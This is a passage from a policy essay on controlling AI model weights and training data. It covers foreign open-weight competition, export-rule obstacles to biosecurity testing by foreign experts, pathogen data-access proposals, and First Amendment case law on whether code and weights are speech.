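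### The case against control

Opponents first point out that most of what these models learn is already public. Controlling the weights would block a convenient source but leave the original documents available. This objection is strongest for models that mostly repeat published material and weakest for the synthesizing model, which could save a beginner months of work.

Foreign competition is a more serious difficulty. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) observes that limits on chips have reduced Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from developing highly competitive open-weight models, partly because better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. In early 2026 Özcan and colleagues put the performance gap between the best open-weight and closed systems at about 15 percent. By September an article in Lawfare described Kimi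 K3, a Chinese model, as within reach of the leading American models.

If an equally capable foreign model is free to download, an American control hardly raises the cost of the capability, so k in the formula is close to 1 and the delay is close to zero. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal of the June 2026 order showed how hard it was to maintain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. That may partly explain the reversal, but the government also obtained new safeguards from Anthropic before it withdrew the order. Another Just Security article accepts that export controls can delay a rival but questions whether they can succeed once developers worldwide are adapting open models.

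However, two models with similar overall scores may differ greatly in the information they can provide about a particular weapon, especially if one developer filtered its data and the other didn't. An official would need to compare the models on the dangerous subject itself. Foreign availability is also an argument against a country acting alone. It would not apply if all the countries with leading developers adopted the same control, though no such agreement exists.

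Classification also takes time. An export authorization can take a month or more, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, while developers try to finish their safety tests within weeks. Mark and Scher support approval regulation in principle but warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. A government could set deadlines and hire more specialists, but a model may no longer be among the best after waiting three months for a decision.

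### Safety testing by foreign experts

Export rules may already be making models less safe by obstructing the people who test them. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that AI companies ask biosecurity specialists to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the best specialists are Canadian, British or European. Their test questions, the model's answers and the reports on its weaknesses can all contain controlled information, so showing them to a British colleague in California may be a deemed export.

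The exclusion for published information rarely covers a company's confidential test results, so the obstacles to sharing them depend on which rules apply. Under the EAR, a company can share certain biological technology without a license with nationals of the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports. Many testers qualify. ITAR is much stricter because its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. The agencies that administer these rules can both issue authorizations that last several years, but these don't help a company that needs to add a new expert quickly.

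American testers also can't be sure their work is legal under the EAR, which forbid Americans anywhere in the world to provide services they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think testing a model in good faith should not count as such a service, but BIS has not confirmed this. Because a mistake could lead to prison, a researcher might reasonably hesitate to rely on an unwritten exception.

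Companies can respond by using only American testers, delaying the release or testing less. In an October 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI described export controls as an obstacle to safety testing and asked for general authorizations covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. At least one large developer therefore considers the problem real, but neither the submission nor Bloomfield and colleagues' work shows how many tests the rules have prevented.

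They want to keep the controls, which also give companies a reason to find out what their models might reveal. They propose clear guidance, fast decisions and narrow exemptions for approved organizations. Conditions for an exemption might include screening staff, accepting foreign testers only from low-risk countries, keeping records for the government and allowing audits.

Controlling the weights could make the problem worse. A foreign tester may now need permission to see certain questions and answers. If the weights themselves were controlled technology, a foreign researcher might need a license to study them directly, even for research unrelated to weapons. Any of the first three rules would therefore need an exemption for safety research.

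### Restricting the data instead

Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by controlling the most dangerous data before anyone trains on it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposed that governments, research funders and other organizations limit access to a narrow set of data on pathogens. Its Biosecurity Data Levels would sort datasets by how much they could contribute to dangerous AI abilities, with stricter access conditions at each level. Almost all other scientific data would stay open, and governments would review the restrictions regularly.

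Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, and compares it to the rules for sensitive health records. Under those rules, scientists can often study patients' data but can't freely post it online. The comparison shows that research can continue under restricted access, though pathogen data could threaten many more people than a health record, which mainly threatens the patient's privacy.

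The proposal suits specialized biological models particularly well. They learn from expensive laboratory measurements, so a dataset may have only one source. In experiments, protein models trained without viral data did worse at tasks involving viruses. Models can infer some facts that no document gives, so Axios goes too far in stating that AI systems can only create applications based on what is in their training data. Still, a model can hardly infer the results of thousands of experiments that are absent from that data. General language models are a harder case because they learn biology from many papers and web pages that nobody can now withdraw.

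For the same reason, Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, wants to focus on the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years. She considers it an open question whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a wider range. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that keeping large amounts of data out of AI training would be impractical and more likely to hinder research. This is a strong objection to broad restrictions, but it does not directly contradict a proposal that leaves most data open.

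A new epidemic would be a difficult test even for a narrow system. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise praises the framework, asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Data about a new virus could be the most sensitive and the most urgently needed, so the system would need a procedure, designed in advance, for releasing such data within hours.

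RAND has considered a similar approach to military drones. ThinkTankWeekly's *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026) summarizes RAND's February report as recommending that regulators focus more on specialized military training data and less on hardware, which is now widely available. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *RAND’s message is bracing*, a longer summary written by ChatGPT, presents the idea more tentatively, as something regulators might do in the future.

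According to the longer summary, drones can often fly themselves using chips too weak for export controls to cover. Data for training them to operate without GPS or under fire has few civilian uses, so controlling it would do less harm to ordinary business than controlling chips. Governments might then also control models derived from such data, which would be an inheritance rule for one narrow category. But they would first have to define military training data and find a way to tell which models had learned from it. Memorization tests could help with text, but a drone model may reproduce nothing that an inspector could recognize, so developers' records would probably be better evidence.

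One clear advantage of data controls over controls on weights is that an official can read a dataset. But data controls do not affect models that already exist, and a foreign laboratory can collect its own data.

### Free-speech limits in the United States

Any U.S. control on publishing weights could face a First Amendment challenge as a restriction on speech. If a rule restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Rules that do not depend on content face intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial relation to an important interest.

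The best-known cases on software concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, and the State Department refused permission for both. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts the litigation in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. An appeals court held that the source code was speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The court expressly left object code undecided. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before a new ruling, so *Bernstein* has no legal force, though other courts often cite it.

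In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but said judges should consider what the code does when they assess the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

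Rozenshtein thinks weights are more like object code, because people do not use them to communicate with each other and even experts cannot read them. He also rejects the argument that weights must be expressive because one can learn from studying them. As the legal scholar Orin Kerr observed, one can learn how a padlock works by taking it apart, but that does not make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as when someone distributes weights to protest regulation or when a restriction keeps people from using AI models at all.

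Mark and Scher agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects the text people produce with a model, as an extension of their own speech. The legal scholar Salib would give outputs less protection because, he argues, no protected speaker is communicating through them. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, would give outputs full protection, based on the public's right to receive information from any source and the editorial choices companies make when they select training data and design safeguards.

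Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, applies a similar argument to the weights. He regards them as data rather than instructions, and argues that the data represents a collection of speech that people chose and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated selecting other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do much of the selecting. Paradis also argues that numbers can be speech even if people can't read them, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either.

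The compact disc comparison answers the argument about readability well, but it helps less with the question of what the weights communicate. Somebody chose the message on a disc, whereas a model can produce contradictory messages that nobody chose. Paradis acknowledges this difference but finds no rule in existing law that makes it decisive. His comparison works best for memorized text. This creates a problem for the government, because the better it proves that a file contains a particular report, the more the file resembles a publication of that report.

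Even if weights are speech, the government could still restrict some of them. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful negotiation to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. They think a court might accept a similar argument about models that help people make biological weapons. They also mention an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, who tried and failed to get the charge dismissed by arguing that code is speech. Blocking research before it is published, as in *The Progressive*, would be much harder to defend.

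It is unclear whether courts will treat weights as speech, so Vagle recommends that any system for licensing them include clear criteria, quick decisions and access to the courts, and that the government have to justify each refusal. This seems sensible even if weights are not speech, since a developer would still want a prompt and reasoned decision.

Some of the four rules would probably be easier to defend in court than others. Inheritance and extractability rules depend on what information a file contains, so a judge who considered weights to be speech might well apply strict scrutiny to them. A computation threshold doesn't depend on content, although Paradis would apply strict scrutiny even to rules about a model's size. Capability tests fall in between, because a test for dangerous biological knowledge has to examine what the model writes. End-use rules are probably the easiest to defend,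 at least when they punish someone for helping a weapons program rather than for publishing a file.
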